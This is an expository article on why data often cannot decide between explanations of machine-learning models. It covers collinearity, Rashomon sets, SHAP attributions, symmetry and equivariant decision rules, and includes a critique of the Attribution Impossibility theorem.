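# Identifiability limits in explaining machine-learning models

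## What does it mean that data cannot decide between explanations?

In statistics, a hypothesis or quantity is identifiable if the probability distribution of the available data and the stated assumptions together determine it uniquely. Explanations in machine learning often lack this property. Several answers may fit the evidence equally well when an analyst asks which input features matter to a prediction, which of two variables causes the other, or which internal mechanism of a neural network produces some behaviour. Econometricians and psychologists had the same problem in the first half of the twentieth century, when they tried to infer economic behaviour or mental abilities from observations that several theories could explain.

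Most of the difficulty appears in a small regression problem. Suppose an outcome y equals x1 + x2 plus noise, where the noise is independent of the features and has variance 1. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.99. All the variables are normally distributed. Two instruments measuring the same physical quantity would give features like these, which statisticians call collinear. An analyst who does not know how y is generated fits a linear model with one coefficient per feature and asks how much each feature contributes.

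The true coefficients are (1, 1). Moving them to (1.5, 0.5) changes every prediction by 0.5 × (x1 − x2), which is close to zero because the features nearly coincide, and the expected squared error rises by only 0.25 × 2(1 − 0.99) = 0.005. Moving them to (1.5, 1.5) changes every prediction by 0.5 × (x1 + x2) and adds 0.25 × 2(1 + 0.99) = 0.995, about 200 times as much. In general, if the sum of the coefficients is off by s and their difference by d, the added error is 0.995s² + 0.005d². The data therefore determine the sum well but the difference hardly at all, so the model with coefficients (1.5, 0.5) predicts almost as well as the true model even though it gives x1 three times the weight of x2.

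### Exact equivalence

If the correlation rises to 1, so that x1 and x2 are equal in every observation, predictions depend only on the sum of the coefficients. The pairs (1, 1), (1.5, 0.5), (2, 0) and (−7, 9) all give the data the same distribution. Hypotheses that do this are observationally equivalent. The definition goes back to *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (Koopmans and Reiersøl, 1950), which uses "structure" to mean a complete specification of the process behind the observations. In that paper, a structure is identifiable if no other structure that the assumptions allow generates the same distribution. When a structure is not identifiable, some of its characteristics may still have the same value in every equivalent structure. Such a characteristic is an identified quantity. At correlation 1, neither coefficient is identifiable, nor is their difference, but their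 sum is an identified quantity with the value 2.

A larger sample cannot decide between explanations that predict the same distribution of observations. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, divided inference into two steps, from the observations to their distribution and from the distribution to the structure behind it. More observations improve only the first step. Jiao, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Identifiability*, give a short proof for independent repetitions of the same observation. The distribution of a whole sample is the product of the distributions of its single observations, so two hypotheses that predict the same distribution for one observation also predict the same distribution for a million. Any procedure that uses only the data therefore behaves identically under both hypotheses. If the two were equally probable beforehand,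 the procedure picks the wrong one half the time.

Whether data can decide between explanations can depend on the assumptions made. Koopmans and Reiersøl give the example of a straight-line relation between two quantities, both observed with normally distributed errors. If the underlying quantities are also normal, five numbers (two means, two variances and a covariance) completely describe the observed distribution, and any slope can reproduce them, provided that the true quantity on the horizontal axis varies little enough. If the underlying quantities are not normal, the shape of the observed distribution determines the slope. An analyst could thus obtain a unique answer by assuming non-normality. Koopmans and Reiersøl recognized this temptation and asked that assumptions rest on prior knowledge of the phenomenon, and possibly on simplicity, but never on the wish to make an interesting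 quantity identifiable.

Hypotheses that predict the same distribution for one kind of data can make different predictions about another kind, which is why the ambiguity matters in practice. Zhang (2026), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols*, considered a process with four time points and a benchmark that contains only the first value and the average of all four. Two different patterns of correlation over time give this benchmark exactly the same distribution. A study that measured the second and third points instead could explain 68% of the variance of the average under one pattern and 83% under the other. No amount of benchmark data can show which figure is right, but measurements at other time points could.

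### Near-equivalence

At a correlation of 0.99, the hypotheses (1, 1) and (1.5, 0.5) give the data slightly different distributions, so they are not equivalent. If both are equally probable beforehand, the best possible guess about which one generated a sample is wrong about 36% of the time with 100 observations, 13% with 1,000 and 0.02% with 10,000. At a correlation of 1, it would be wrong 50% of the time at every sample size.

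The same contrast appears in the precision of the fitted coefficients. With 100 observations, ordinary least squares estimates their sum with a standard error of about 0.10 and their difference with one of about 1.41. Estimating the difference as precisely as the sum takes 199 times as many observations. Jiao and colleagues call this kind of ambiguity practical non-identifiability, and distinguish it from structural non-identifiability, in which the hypotheses are exactly equivalent. The distinction is clear in theory, but it can make little difference to someone who can collect only a limited amount of data. At a correlation of 0.9999, the factor of 199 becomes 19,999, so more data would resolve the ambiguity in principle but not in practice.

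### The Rashomon set

In machine learning, the problem arose in work on prediction. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named the "Rashomon effect" after Kurosawa's film, in which four people give very different accounts of the same incident. He meant that many different models in a class often have about the same minimum error. For instance, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a linear regression. Many of these subsets usually come within 1% of the lowest residual error, so which variables appear important depends on the subset chosen. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data from different random starting weights, and reached 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He reported this experiment only briefly, as an illustration, but later work has found the effect in high-stakes settings. *The Rashomon Importance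 Distribution* (2023) cites cases from healthcare, finance and the prediction of reoffending.

Breiman criticized the habit of fitting one convenient model and reading its coefficients as facts about nature. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) restates this criticism as an identification problem, arguing that if many different models are equally good, an analyst cannot determine which of them generated the data.

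*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) formalizes the effect as a Rashomon set, which contains every model in a chosen class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of a reference model. The natural reference is the best model in the class, but that model is usually unknown, so the paper also allows a reference fixed in advance, such as a flowchart that a hospital already uses. Any reference from within the class yields a set that contains the one built on the best model. The paper also defines a version that uses the loss measured on the sample, because only that version can be computed.

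In the regression example, the lowest attainable expected loss is 1, the variance of the noise. With a tolerance of 0.02, the Rashomon set is a long, thin ellipse. Within it, the sum of the coefficients stays between 1.86 and 2.14, while their difference ranges from −2 to 2. The models at its two ends, (2, 0) and (0, 2), each ignore one of the features.

Belonging to the same Rashomon set is a weaker relation than observational equivalence. It depends on a tolerance the analyst picks and compares models by how well they predict, whereas equivalence compares hypotheses by the data they would generate. The models (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) have the same expected loss of 1.005, so any difference in their performance on a test set of any size is due to chance. As hypotheses about how the data arose, both are false, and 10,000 observations would nearly always show this.

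### Attributions and SHAP

Many explanations of models assign each input feature an attribution, a number meant to measure how much the model relies on that feature. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. A "value function" gives the model's average prediction when only some of the features are known. SHAP reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one changes this average, and averages the changes over all possible orders. The attributions add up to the prediction minus a baseline, which is the average prediction when no feature is known.

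For an input with x1 = x2 = 1, the model (1.5, 0.5) predicts 2, and its baseline is 0. If the value function fills in an unknown feature with random values drawn independently of the known one, revealing x1 raises the expected prediction by 1.5 and revealing x2 raises it by 0.5, in either order, so these are the attributions. The model (1, 1) gets attributions of 1 and 1, and the model (0.5, 1.5) gets 0.5 and 1.5. All three models make the same prediction for this input and have nearly the same overall error, but they rank the features differently. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) starts from such reversals and proves that under collinearity no ranking of features can match the model at hand, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties all at once.

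A large Rashomon set does not guarantee conflicting explanations. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, trained 85 models on each of two standard datasets, Californian house prices and wine quality, and kept those with error within 15% of the best. That left 16 models for the houses and 27 for the wines. When they compared the models in pairs using SHAP, the most important feature differed in only 10% to 12% of comparisons. It differed even less often with LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around one input. Spieker and colleagues describe such a weak effect as uncommon in the literature, and they caution that LIME may give the same top feature for models that really differ. Explanations of good models may agree when one feature dominates the dataset, unlike in the regression example, where the features are interchangeable by construction.

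### Swapping the features

In the regression example, x1 and x2 are interchangeable in the sense that swapping their labels doesn't change the joint distribution of features and outcome. This holds because the two features have the same variance and the same true coefficient. The transformations that leave a problem unchanged make up its symmetry group. Here the group has two members, swapping the labels and doing nothing. With ten interchangeable features it would have 3,628,800, one for each way of ordering them. A candidate's orbit is the set of candidates that the group can turn it into. For example, (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) form one orbit, and (1, 1) forms another by itself.

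All members of an orbit have the same expected loss, because the swap changes neither the distribution of the data nor the way errors are counted. Expected loss can therefore distinguish between orbits but not between members of the same orbit. An equivariant rule, whose output swaps whenever its input does, has no built-in preference that would break the tie. Real problems are seldom exactly symmetric. If the true coefficients were 1.1 and 0.9, the model (1.5, 0.5) would have a lower expected squared error than its mirror image, but only by 0.004. Near-symmetry therefore results in near-equivalence, where one candidate fits better by a margin too small to detect in a modest sample.

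### The world, the training procedure and the trained model

The question "How important is x1?" can be about the world that produced the data, the models that a training procedure tends to produce, or one particular trained model. Each version of the question can be ambiguous for a different reason.

Data may be unable to decide between explanations of the world because they don't identify the process that produced them, or because there are too few of them to pin it down. Breiman insisted that conclusions drawn from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism, not nature's, and the two can differ even when the model predicts perfectly. Suppose that one sensor records a signal plus interference and a second sensor records only the interference. The best model for predicting the signal subtracts the second reading from the first, although the second reading by itself carries no information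 about the signal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) finds that partial dependence plots, which chart a model's average output against one feature, show an effect for a suppressor whenever it correlates with the other feature. The plot describes the model's function correctly but is misleading about how the feature relates to the outcome.

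For a training procedure, the ambiguity comes from chance in the sample or in the training itself. Least squares on 100 observations from the regression example gives x1 the larger coefficient in half of all samples and x2 in the other half, often by a wide margin. Caraker and colleagues describe a credit model in which income and the ratio of debt to income are strongly correlated, and retraining on identical data with another random seed can change which of them appears to be the main driver. The analyst can repeat the training many times and describe the spread of results, which is well defined even though no single run represents it.

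A question can also have very different answers for a fitting algorithm and for a model it produces. Fisher and colleagues distinguish how much a given model relies on a feature, which they measure by scrambling the feature's values, from how much a fitting algorithm relies on it, which one measures by deleting the feature and training again. Scrambling x1 in the model (1, 1) triples its expected squared error, from 1 to 3. Deleting x1 and refitting raises the error only to 1.02, because the new model can use x2 instead. Someone deciding whether to keep paying for the x1 instrument needs the error after refitting, while someone worried that the instrument may fail while the present model is in use needs the error after scrambling.

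Anyone can read the coefficients (1.5, 0.5) off a single trained model, so nothing remains to be estimated, but the question of how much the model relies on each feature can still be ambiguous. Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP is the only additive method with three desirable properties, but their proof takes the value function as given. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the choice of value function has its own consequences. The attributions of 1.5 and 0.5 came from filling in an unknown feature without regard to the known one. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), Lundberg and Lee originally defined the value function differently, as the model's expected output given the known features. Under that definition, learning that x1 = 1 also raises the expected value of x2 to 0.99, and whichever feature comes first gets most of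 the credit for the change in the prediction. Averaged over both orders, the attributions are 1.005 and 0.995. The same model at the same input therefore relies on x1 three times as much as on x2, or about equally on both, depending on how the value function treats an unknown feature.

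## What can a decision rule select when the candidates are symmetric?

When x1 and x2 are equal in every observation, the coefficient pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) give the data the same distribution, although only x1 matters under the first pair and only x2 under the second. An analyst can choose between them by alphabetical order, a coin toss or some calculation on the sample, or can decline to choose and report both. Each of these procedures is a decision rule, which takes data, and sometimes a random number, and returns a choice, a tie or a set. Some limits hold for every decision rule, and stricter ones hold for equivariant rules, which treat the candidates symmetrically.

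### Guessing among equivalent hypotheses

Suppose that k hypotheses are observationally equivalent and a rule selects one of them. The probability that the rule selects a given hypothesis is the same whichever hypothesis is true, even if the rule uses a random number. These k probabilities add up to at most 1, so the smallest is at most 1/k. If the hypothesis with the smallest probability is true, the rule is right with probability at most 1/k.

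The argument does not depend on symmetry. For example, the candidates could be the pairs (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). A rule that always returns (1, 1) is right every time if that is the true pair and never otherwise. A rule that picks one of the three with equal probability is right a third of the time whichever pair is true, and no rule can guarantee a higher rate. If the three are equally probable beforehand, every rule that returns one of them each time, including these two, is right a third of the time on average.

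A rule that returns a set of equivalent hypotheses can include the true one more reliably only by returning larger sets on average. The average number of hypotheses in the set equals the sum of their probabilities of being included. With three equivalent hypotheses, a rule that includes the true one at least 95% of the time, whichever it is, must therefore return at least 3 × 0.95 = 2.85 hypotheses on average.

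The bound loosens gradually as hypotheses move away from exact equivalence. With two hypotheses, no rule can guarantee a success rate above (1 + t)/2, where t is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. For the pairs (1, 1) and (1.5, 0.5), with a correlation of 0.99 and 100 observations, t is about 0.28, so the guarantee is at most 64%.

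Patel and Soltanalian (2026), in *The Structure Gap*, use the case k = 2 to show the limits of learning from examples alone. They divide the possible inputs into M equally probable cells, each with an unknown yes-or-no label, and give a learner N labelled examples. If no example falls in a cell, the training data fit both labels equally well, and any prediction there is no better than chance. The worst-case error of any learner is therefore at least ½(1 − 1/M)^N. With 1,000 cells, this lower bound is 18% after 1,000 examples and 0.3% after 5,000. More data help in this problem because new examples eventually reach the unseen cells, whereas further observations of x1 and x2 never distinguish (2, 0) from (0, 2).

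Symmetry is a common source of equivalent hypotheses. In a mixture model, which describes a population as a mix of subgroups, renaming the subgroups does not change the distribution of the data. Three distinct subgroups can be labelled 1, 2 and 3 in six ways, so no rule can guarantee the right labelling more than a sixth of the time. The unlabelled collection of subgroups may still be identified. Mallik (2026), in *Quotient EM Under Misspecification*, concludes more generally that when a group of transformations connects equivalent parameter values, an analyst can hope to estimate the orbit (the full set of values connected this way) but not a particular member of it. An error measure that distinguishes between members of one orbit is then unsuitable, because no estimator can drive it to zero.

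### When a transformation leaves the data unchanged

If x1 and x2 are equal in every observation, swapping the two columns leaves the data set unchanged. Let d be the data, g the swap and δ the rule. Equivariance means that δ(g·d) = g·δ(d), that is, swapping the columns and then applying the rule gives the same result as applying the rule and then swapping the names in its answer. Since g·d = d here, δ(d) = g·δ(d), so the swap must also leave the rule's answer unchanged.

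If the question is which of two symmetric features matters more, swapping x1 and x2 turns the answer "x1" into "x2", so a deterministic equivariant rule cannot return either one alone. It can report a tie or the set {x1, x2}, since the swap changes neither. A randomised rule can pick a single feature, but it must pick each with equal probability. With three identical columns, an equivariant rule can return all three features or choose each with probability 1/3. It cannot always return the pair {x1, x2}, because swapping x2 and x3 turns that pair into {x1, x3}.

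If the rule must select the coefficients instead, the swap leaves (1, 1) unchanged, and an equivariant rule may return it without any tie. One version of least squares returns (1, 1) because, among all the pairs that fit equally well, it picks the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which is 2 for (1, 1) and 4 for (2, 0). But the data support (1, 1) no better than (2, 0), so (1, 1) may be false even though it is the only candidate that respects the symmetry. The 1/k bound applies as before.

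A rule can also favour one candidate unintentionally. The lasso is a form of regression that penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients. If columns are identical, every way of dividing a positive total coefficient between them gives the same fit and the same penalty. A common algorithm for computing the lasso updates one coefficient at a time, starting from zero, so it assigns the whole total to whichever of these columns comes first. Reordering the columns therefore changes which feature appears "important", even though the data are the same.

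*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) finds a symmetry of this kind in a benchmark for automated driving, where a fixed logic derives driving decisions from yes-or-no concepts about the scene. Flipping the concept "follow" always produces a different assignment of concepts but never changes the decision, so the assignments behind each decision come in pairs (orbits of size two). None of the eight reachable decisions therefore determines the concepts behind it, and a model can learn to decide correctly while using the wrong concepts. This analysis covers every logically possible assignment. The paper treats a restriction to physically consistent scenes as a separate problem, because removing some assignments can change which symmetries remain.

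A known symmetry of the function being learned can also reduce ambiguity. One observed value of an equivariant function determines its values on the whole orbit of that input. Patel and Soltanalian prove that this helps only on orbits with at least one observation. If two or more values are admissible on an unobserved orbit, two equivariant functions can agree on all the data and differ on that orbit.

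### When only the distribution is symmetric

At a correlation of 0.99, the two columns differ in almost every sample, so swapping them produces a different data set. An equivariant rule can therefore select one column without randomising. The swap leaves the distribution unchanged, so a sample with the columns swapped is exactly as probable as the original.

For every sample in which the rule picks x1, the swapped sample is equally probable, and in it the rule picks x2. Each feature therefore wins equally often. In general, let D be a random data set, a any answer and g any transformation that preserves the distribution of D. Then

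Pr(δ(D) = g·a) = Pr(δ(g⁻¹·D) = a) = Pr(δ(D) = a).

The first step uses equivariance and the second uses the symmetry of the distribution. If the rule always picks one member of an orbit of size k, it picks each member with probability 1/k. If it can also report a tie instead of picking a member, the members share the remaining probability equally.

The feature with the larger coefficient can look convincingly better in a single sample. In about 48% of samples of 100 observations from the regression example, the two least-squares coefficients differ by more than 1. With 10,000 observations, the standard error of their difference is a tenth as large, but x1 still has the larger coefficient only half the time. Two analysts with independent samples therefore choose different features half the time. With three interchangeable features, they disagree about the top feature with probability 1 − 3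 × (1/3)² = 2/3.

The rule selects each candidate equally often only if the candidates are exactly symmetric. If the true coefficients were 1.1 and 0.9, the rule would select x1 in about 56% of samples of 100 observations and 92% of samples of 10,000. In a small sample, this problem would be hard to tell from the symmetric one.

A rule can also pick a winner only when the evidence looks strong. For example, it might report a tie unless the estimated coefficients differ by at least two standard errors. In the symmetric case, this rule reports a tie in about 95% of samples, and x1 and x2 each win in about half of the rest. The rule is equivariant, so an equivariant rule can choose in some samples and abstain in others.

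### The Hunt–Stein theorem

None of this requires an analyst to use an equivariant rule. Always choosing the alphabetically first of two equivalent hypotheses is right as often, on average over the two, as tossing a coin. The Hunt–Stein theorem, which dates back to work by Gilbert Hunt and Charles Stein in the 1940s, gives a worst-case reason for using an equivariant rule.

The theorem applies when one can transform the data, the hypotheses and the answers together without changing the problem. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026), for example, works with shifts. Adding a constant to the observations moves the parameter and the estimate by corresponding amounts, and the loss stays the same because it depends only on the distance between estimate and target. Under the theorem's conditions, for any rule there is an equivariant rule, possibly randomised, whose worst-case expected loss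 is no higher. An analyst looking for a minimax rule, which has the lowest possible worst-case expected loss, can therefore consider only equivariant rules.

For a finite group, the proof constructs a new rule from any given rule. The new rule draws one of the group's transformations uniformly at random, applies it to the data, applies the original rule to the result, and then undoes the transformation on the answer. This new rule is equivariant, and its expected loss under any hypothesis is the average of the original rule's expected losses over that hypothesis's orbit, so it cannot exceed the largest of those losses.

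Suppose that a swap exchanges two hypotheses, and that a rule errs 10% of the time under the first and 30% under the second. The averaged rule errs 20% of the time under both, which lowers the worst-case error rate from 30% to 20%. If a rule always picks the first of two equivalent hypotheses, averaging lowers its worst-case error rate from 100% to 50%, or to 67% if there are three such hypotheses. But averaging can raise the overall error rate when one hypothesis is known to be more common. If the first hypothesis holds in nine cases out of ten, the original rule errs in 12% of cases and the averaged rule in 20%.

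Some infinite groups, such as the shifts of the real line, have no uniform probability distribution, so a rule cannot draw from them with equal probabilities. *Classical Sufficiency in Quantum Statistical Experiments* (2026) faces this problem with displacements in a plane and uses an approximately invariant average instead. On a line, one can draw a shift uniformly between −1,000 and 1,000. Moving that interval by 1 puts only 0.05% of the probability outside the original interval, and a longer interval reduces this share further. Groups that allow such increasingly invariant averages are called amenable. According to *E-Statistics, Group Invariance and Anytime Valid Testing* (2022), they include all finite, compact, commutative and solvable groups. The standard example of a group that is not amenable is the free group on two elements, which consists of all strings of two symbols and their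 inverses, where the only simplification is that a symbol cancels its own inverse when they are adjacent.

The theorem has other conditions besides amenability. For hypothesis tests, *Global optimality under amenable symmetry constraints* (2024) requires that the group preserve both the null hypothesis and the alternative, and that all the distributions have densities with respect to one common measure that the group also preserves. For estimators, *A unified minimax result for restricted parameter spaces* (2012) also requires that a minimax procedure exist. Machine-learning problems often have suitable groups. *Adversarial Monte Carlo Meta-Learning of Optimal Prediction Procedures* (2020) proves a variant of the theorem for procedures that learn to predict, with a group that combines permutations of the features and of the observations with shifts and changes of scale.

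Permutations of a finite list of features, models or graphs form a finite group, so the elementary construction is enough. In such cases, the symmetry itself is usually the doubtful assumption. Karim and Chlon (2026), in *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written*, calculate how imposing a false symmetry affects prediction loss. If a predictor must give the same answer whichever of several views of a situation it receives, its best achievable loss is at least as high as that of the least informative view. In their robot data, the correct future frame ranked 6.6th on average with predictions from one camera and 23.3rd with predictions from another. Treating the two cameras as interchangeable would lose the better camera's advantage.

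Even when all the conditions hold, being minimax is only a weak reason to choose an estimator. *A unified minimax result for restricted parameter spaces* shows that a minimax estimator can remain minimax after prior knowledge rules out part of the parameter space, even if it sometimes returns excluded values. For example, the sample mean of normal data is still minimax for squared error when the analyst knows that the true mean is positive, although replacing any negative estimate with zero would bring it closer to the true mean.

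### The Symmetric Bayes Dichotomy

Caraker and colleagues present the Hunt–Stein theorem as a result about Bayes-optimal rules, which minimise the average loss rather than the worst-case loss. They build on it a general theorem that they call the Symmetric Bayes Dichotomy, and apply this general theorem to feature rankings, model selection and causal graphs.

The theorem concerns a finite set Θ of possible decisions and a population of possible data, where each item d has a best decision θ*(d). For feature rankings, d is a trained model and θ*(d) is the ranking of features by that model's attributions. A group acts on Θ and preserves the distribution of θ*(d), so every member of an orbit is the best decision equally often. The correct answer therefore varies from draw to draw, whereas in the 1/k bound a single hypothesis is true throughout.

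An estimator takes M draws from the population and returns an element of Θ. Caraker and colleagues call it faithful if its output agrees with θ*(d) for each draw it received, stable if its output does not depend on which draws it received, and complete if it selects exactly one member of each orbit. Its unfaithfulness, U, is the probability that it asserts something that disagrees with the best decision for a random draw.

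For any problem with an orbit of at least two members, the theorem makes three claims:

- A faithful and complete estimator has U of at least 1/k on an orbit of size k.
- The Bayes estimator reports a tie within each orbit and has U = 0.
- No complete estimator has U = 0.

Caraker and colleagues conclude that all achievable methods belong to one of two families. Methods in family A are faithful and complete, and methods in family B average over the population and report ties.

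In the proof of the first claim, an estimator selects a fixed member of the orbit. By symmetry, this member is the best decision for 1/k of the population, so the estimator's choice differs from the best decision for the remaining (k − 1)/k. According to the proof of the second claim, all members of an orbit are equally probable, so the Bayes-optimal decision is the "orbit center", which is treated as a tie. The third claim follows from the first.

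The first claim states a bound of 1/k for an orbit of size k, but its proof gives (k − 1)/k, and the two are equal only for k = 2. For an orbit of three, they are 1/3 and 2/3, and for an orbit of six, 1/6 and 5/6. The stated bound is true but weak, and Caraker and colleagues wrongly infer from it that the problem can become much milder for large orbits, when the chance of a wrong choice actually approaches certainty. They also report that the proof-checking program Lean has verified the dichotomy. Such a check confirms that a formal statement follows from its premises, but not that a bound is as strong as it could be.

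Three interchangeable features can appear in six orders, so a fixed order matches a random one exactly with probability 1/6. Its error rate is 5/6 if every imperfect ranking counts as an error. But an imperfect ranking can still order some pairs correctly. A fixed order gets half of the pairs right on average, so its error rate per pair is 1/2.

The proof also treats a fixed choice as if it were faithful. An estimator that returns θ*(d) is faithful when d is the only draw, but the best decisions for two draws differ with probability (k − 1)/k, and no single answer can then match both. It is simpler, and avoids this problem, to compare the rule's answer with the best decision for a new, independent draw. That decision is equally likely to be any of the k members of the orbit, so it differs from the member the rule returns with probability (k − 1)/k, whether the rule's choice is fixed, random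 or based on earlier draws.

### Where ties come from and what they cost

An estimator in the dichotomy by definition returns an element of Θ, which contains only the individual decisions. If these are "x1 first" and "x2 first", it cannot return a tie. When the k members of an orbit are equally probable and every wrong choice has a loss of 1, each member has an expected loss of (k − 1)/k. All of them are therefore Bayes-optimal, including the alphabetically first. The Bayes estimator reports a tie only if someone adds ties to the permitted answers and gives them a lower expected loss.

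An orbit may also lack a usable centre. The models (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) average to (1, 1), which is the true model in the regression example, but two opposite causal arrows have no average that is also an arrow. Karim and Chlon show that even when an average exists, it can be worse than every prediction that went into it. They score predicted directions in a plane by their cosine with the true direction, so 1 is perfect and −1 is opposite. In their example, three predictions score 1, −0.9 and −0.9, but the direction of their average scores −1. Two opposite directions cancel out and have no average direction. Averaging is safe for predicted probabilities because the logarithmic loss of the average is never higher than the average of the individual losses.

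Ties have U = 0 because Caraker and colleagues count an error only when a method asserts an order, a scoring convention that never penalizes abstention. Suppose instead that a wrong choice has a loss of 1 and a tie has a loss of c. A guess among k symmetric candidates has an expected loss of (k − 1)/k, so a tie is better only if c is lower than that. At c = 0.6, guessing is better with two candidates, where its expected loss is 0.5, but a tie is better with three, where the expected loss from guessing is 0.67. The loss from a tie may be high for a doctor who must start one of two treatments today and low for a scientist who can wait for another experiment.

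A loss function can also penalize partial answers. Suppose the loss is 1 for leaving out the correct candidate, plus a for each name beyond the first. With three symmetric candidates, the average loss is 2/3 for naming one, 1/3 + a for naming two, and 2a for naming all three. If a is 0.2, these losses are 0.67, 0.53 and 0.40, so naming all three is best. If a is 0.4, they are 0.67, 0.73 and 0.80, so naming one is best. The best choice changes at a = 1/3, and naming two is never better than both alternatives.

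The claim that there are only two families is also false. A rule that always picks the alphabetically first member of an orbit is stable and complete. It is outside family A because it does not follow the data, and outside family B because it reports no ties. The proof does not cover such rules because it assumes that any estimator that selects within an orbit is faithful. The table below compares this rule with four others and, like Caraker and colleagues, does not count ties as errors.

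| Rule | U, orbit of two | U, orbit of three | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a single draw | 1/2 | 2/3 | A |
| Pick the alphabetically first | 1/2 | 2/3 | neither |
| Pick at random, ignoring the data | 1/2 | 2/3 | neither |
| Always report a tie | 0 | 0 | B |
| Report a tie 95% of the time, otherwise follow a draw | 0.025 | 0.033 | neither |

In a related theorem about feature rankings, Caraker and colleagues exclude random and set-valued outputs and set aside unfaithful methods as suboptimal. The exclusion rules out the random pick but not the alphabetical rule, which is deterministic and has exactly the same U as family A. The alphabetical rule is also perfectly stable, unlike family A. By the theorem's measures, a rule that ignores the data is therefore at least as good as one that follows a single draw. The alphabetical rule lacks agreement with the particular model or data set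 at hand, but U does not measure this because it compares the answer with a random draw.

Requiring equivariance would exclude the alphabetical rule but still allow a range of rules, from always choosing a candidate to always reporting a tie. A rule that reports a tie with probability τ has U = (1 − τ)(k − 1)/k. The requirement would also be substantive, because an analyst with a reason to favour one candidate, such as its simplicity or an agreed convention, has a reason to reject equivariance. The Hunt–Stein theorem supports equivariance only by a worst-case criterion.

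## Why can no feature ranking be faithful, stable and complete?

In the regression example, the equally good models (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) rank x1 and x2 in opposite orders. A single ranking for both models must either contradict one of them or leave the features tied. Caraker and colleagues build a theorem, the Attribution Impossibility, on this conflict and treat the theorem as a special case of their Symmetric Bayes Dichotomy.

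### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns a class of models and a global attribution for each feature in each model, such as its average absolute SHAP value over a dataset. A ranking is faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever j has the larger attribution in that model. It is stable if it is the same for all models, and complete if it orders every pair of features. The only premise is that, for any two features in a correlated group, the first has the larger attribution in one model and the second has the larger attribution in another. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property.

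Suppose a ranking is faithful to every model, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it ranks one of the two features, say j, above the other, k. Because it is stable, it ranks j above k for every model, including one in which k has the larger attribution. But to be faithful to that model, it must rank k above j, which is a contradiction.

The proof doesn't need completeness. A ranking that is faithful to the first model must place j above k, and one that is faithful to the second must place k above j, so no single ranking can be faithful to both. Under this definition, a tie is unfaithful to either model. Yet Caraker and colleagues present the three properties as a choice of any two, and their scoring treats ties as perfectly faithful. That requires a weaker definition, under which a faithful ranking only has to avoid reversing the model's order. Any two of the properties can then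 be combined. A tie is faithful and stable, a model's own ranking is faithful and complete, and alphabetical order is stable and complete. The proof still shows that no ranking can have all three.

The Rashomon property, as defined, also doesn't require accuracy, so it can hold even if one of the two models predicts badly. Nobody would worry about a disagreement with a bad model. The theorem matters in practice only if equally good models disagree, and the symmetry argument addresses that case.

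### How symmetry produces opposite rankings

Suppose that swapping two features leaves the data distribution unchanged, and that the model class contains the swapped version of each of its models. If a model gives the two features unequal attributions, such as (1.5, 0.5), then exchanging those two columns in its input gives another model in the class with the same expected loss and the attributions reversed, (0.5, 1.5). Linear models, neural networks and tree ensembles all allow such swaps unless someone has built in a preference for particular features.

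Training may never find a mirror-image model, even if one exists. Caraker and colleagues therefore add a theorem about training procedures that treat features symmetrically, meaning that swapping two columns of the data swaps the features in the distribution of trained models. They argue that such a procedure almost never gives two correlated features exactly equal attributions. Each of the two possible orders has probability 1/2, so both occur.

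The preprint describes its argument for the first step as informal. The correlation in a finite sample is almost surely an irrational number, and attributions vary continuously with it, so the argument concludes that exact equality has probability zero. The preprint notes that a rigorous proof would have to show that the random seeds producing a tie form a set of lower dimension. The step can fail, since a tree model that never splits on either feature gives both an attribution of zero. It also conflicts with the preprint's own idealized account of boosting, in which one feature of a group dominates and the rest tie, so that two given features in a group of five tie 60% of the time. The theorem does not need this step, because if ties have some probability p below 1, each order has probability (1 − p)/2 and both still occur.

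A second, more serious gap is that the theorem covers any data-generating process with positive correlation, but the two orders are equally probable only if the features are also interchangeable in the data. In the preprint's simulation with true effects of 1.5 and 0.5, all models ranked the two features the same way, even at a correlation of 0.95. Caraker and colleagues discuss unequal effects as an escape elsewhere, but omit them from what they call the only escapes.

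The figure of 1/2 does not require correlated features. When two independent features have equal effects, least squares gives each of them the larger coefficient in half of all fresh samples. In the simulations with equal effects, the flip rate (the share of pairs of retrained models that order two features in opposite ways) was between 50% and 53% at every correlation from 0.5 to 0.99. Correlation does make unequal features harder to tell apart. With true coefficients of 1.1 and 0.9 and samples of 2,000 observations, two least-squares fits to fresh samples almost never disagree about the order if the features are independent, but they disagree 4.5% of the time at a correlation of 0.9 and 39% of the time at 0.99.

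### Retraining on the same data

The symmetry argument is about the distribution of the data, so the figure of 1/2 applies when each model gets a fresh dataset as well as a new seed. In any one dataset the two columns differ, and a training procedure may favour the same one at every seed. XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient boosting, makes no random choices if every tree uses all rows and columns. When Caraker and colleagues ran it that way, all 50 seeds gave the same ranking. In their introduction, they describe the coin flip as the result of retraining on the same data with another seed, but the theorem does not establish this.

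Randomness in training can make two feature rankings from the same data disagree, though less often on average than rankings from two fresh datasets. Suppose an analyst refits least squares to bootstrap samples, drawn with replacement from the same 100 observations in the regression example. If x1 leads by one standard error in the original data, it leads in about 84% of the refits, and two refits disagree about which feature leads 27% of the time. Averaged over all the datasets the analyst might have had, two refits to the same data disagree about a third of the time, compared with half for two fresh datasets.

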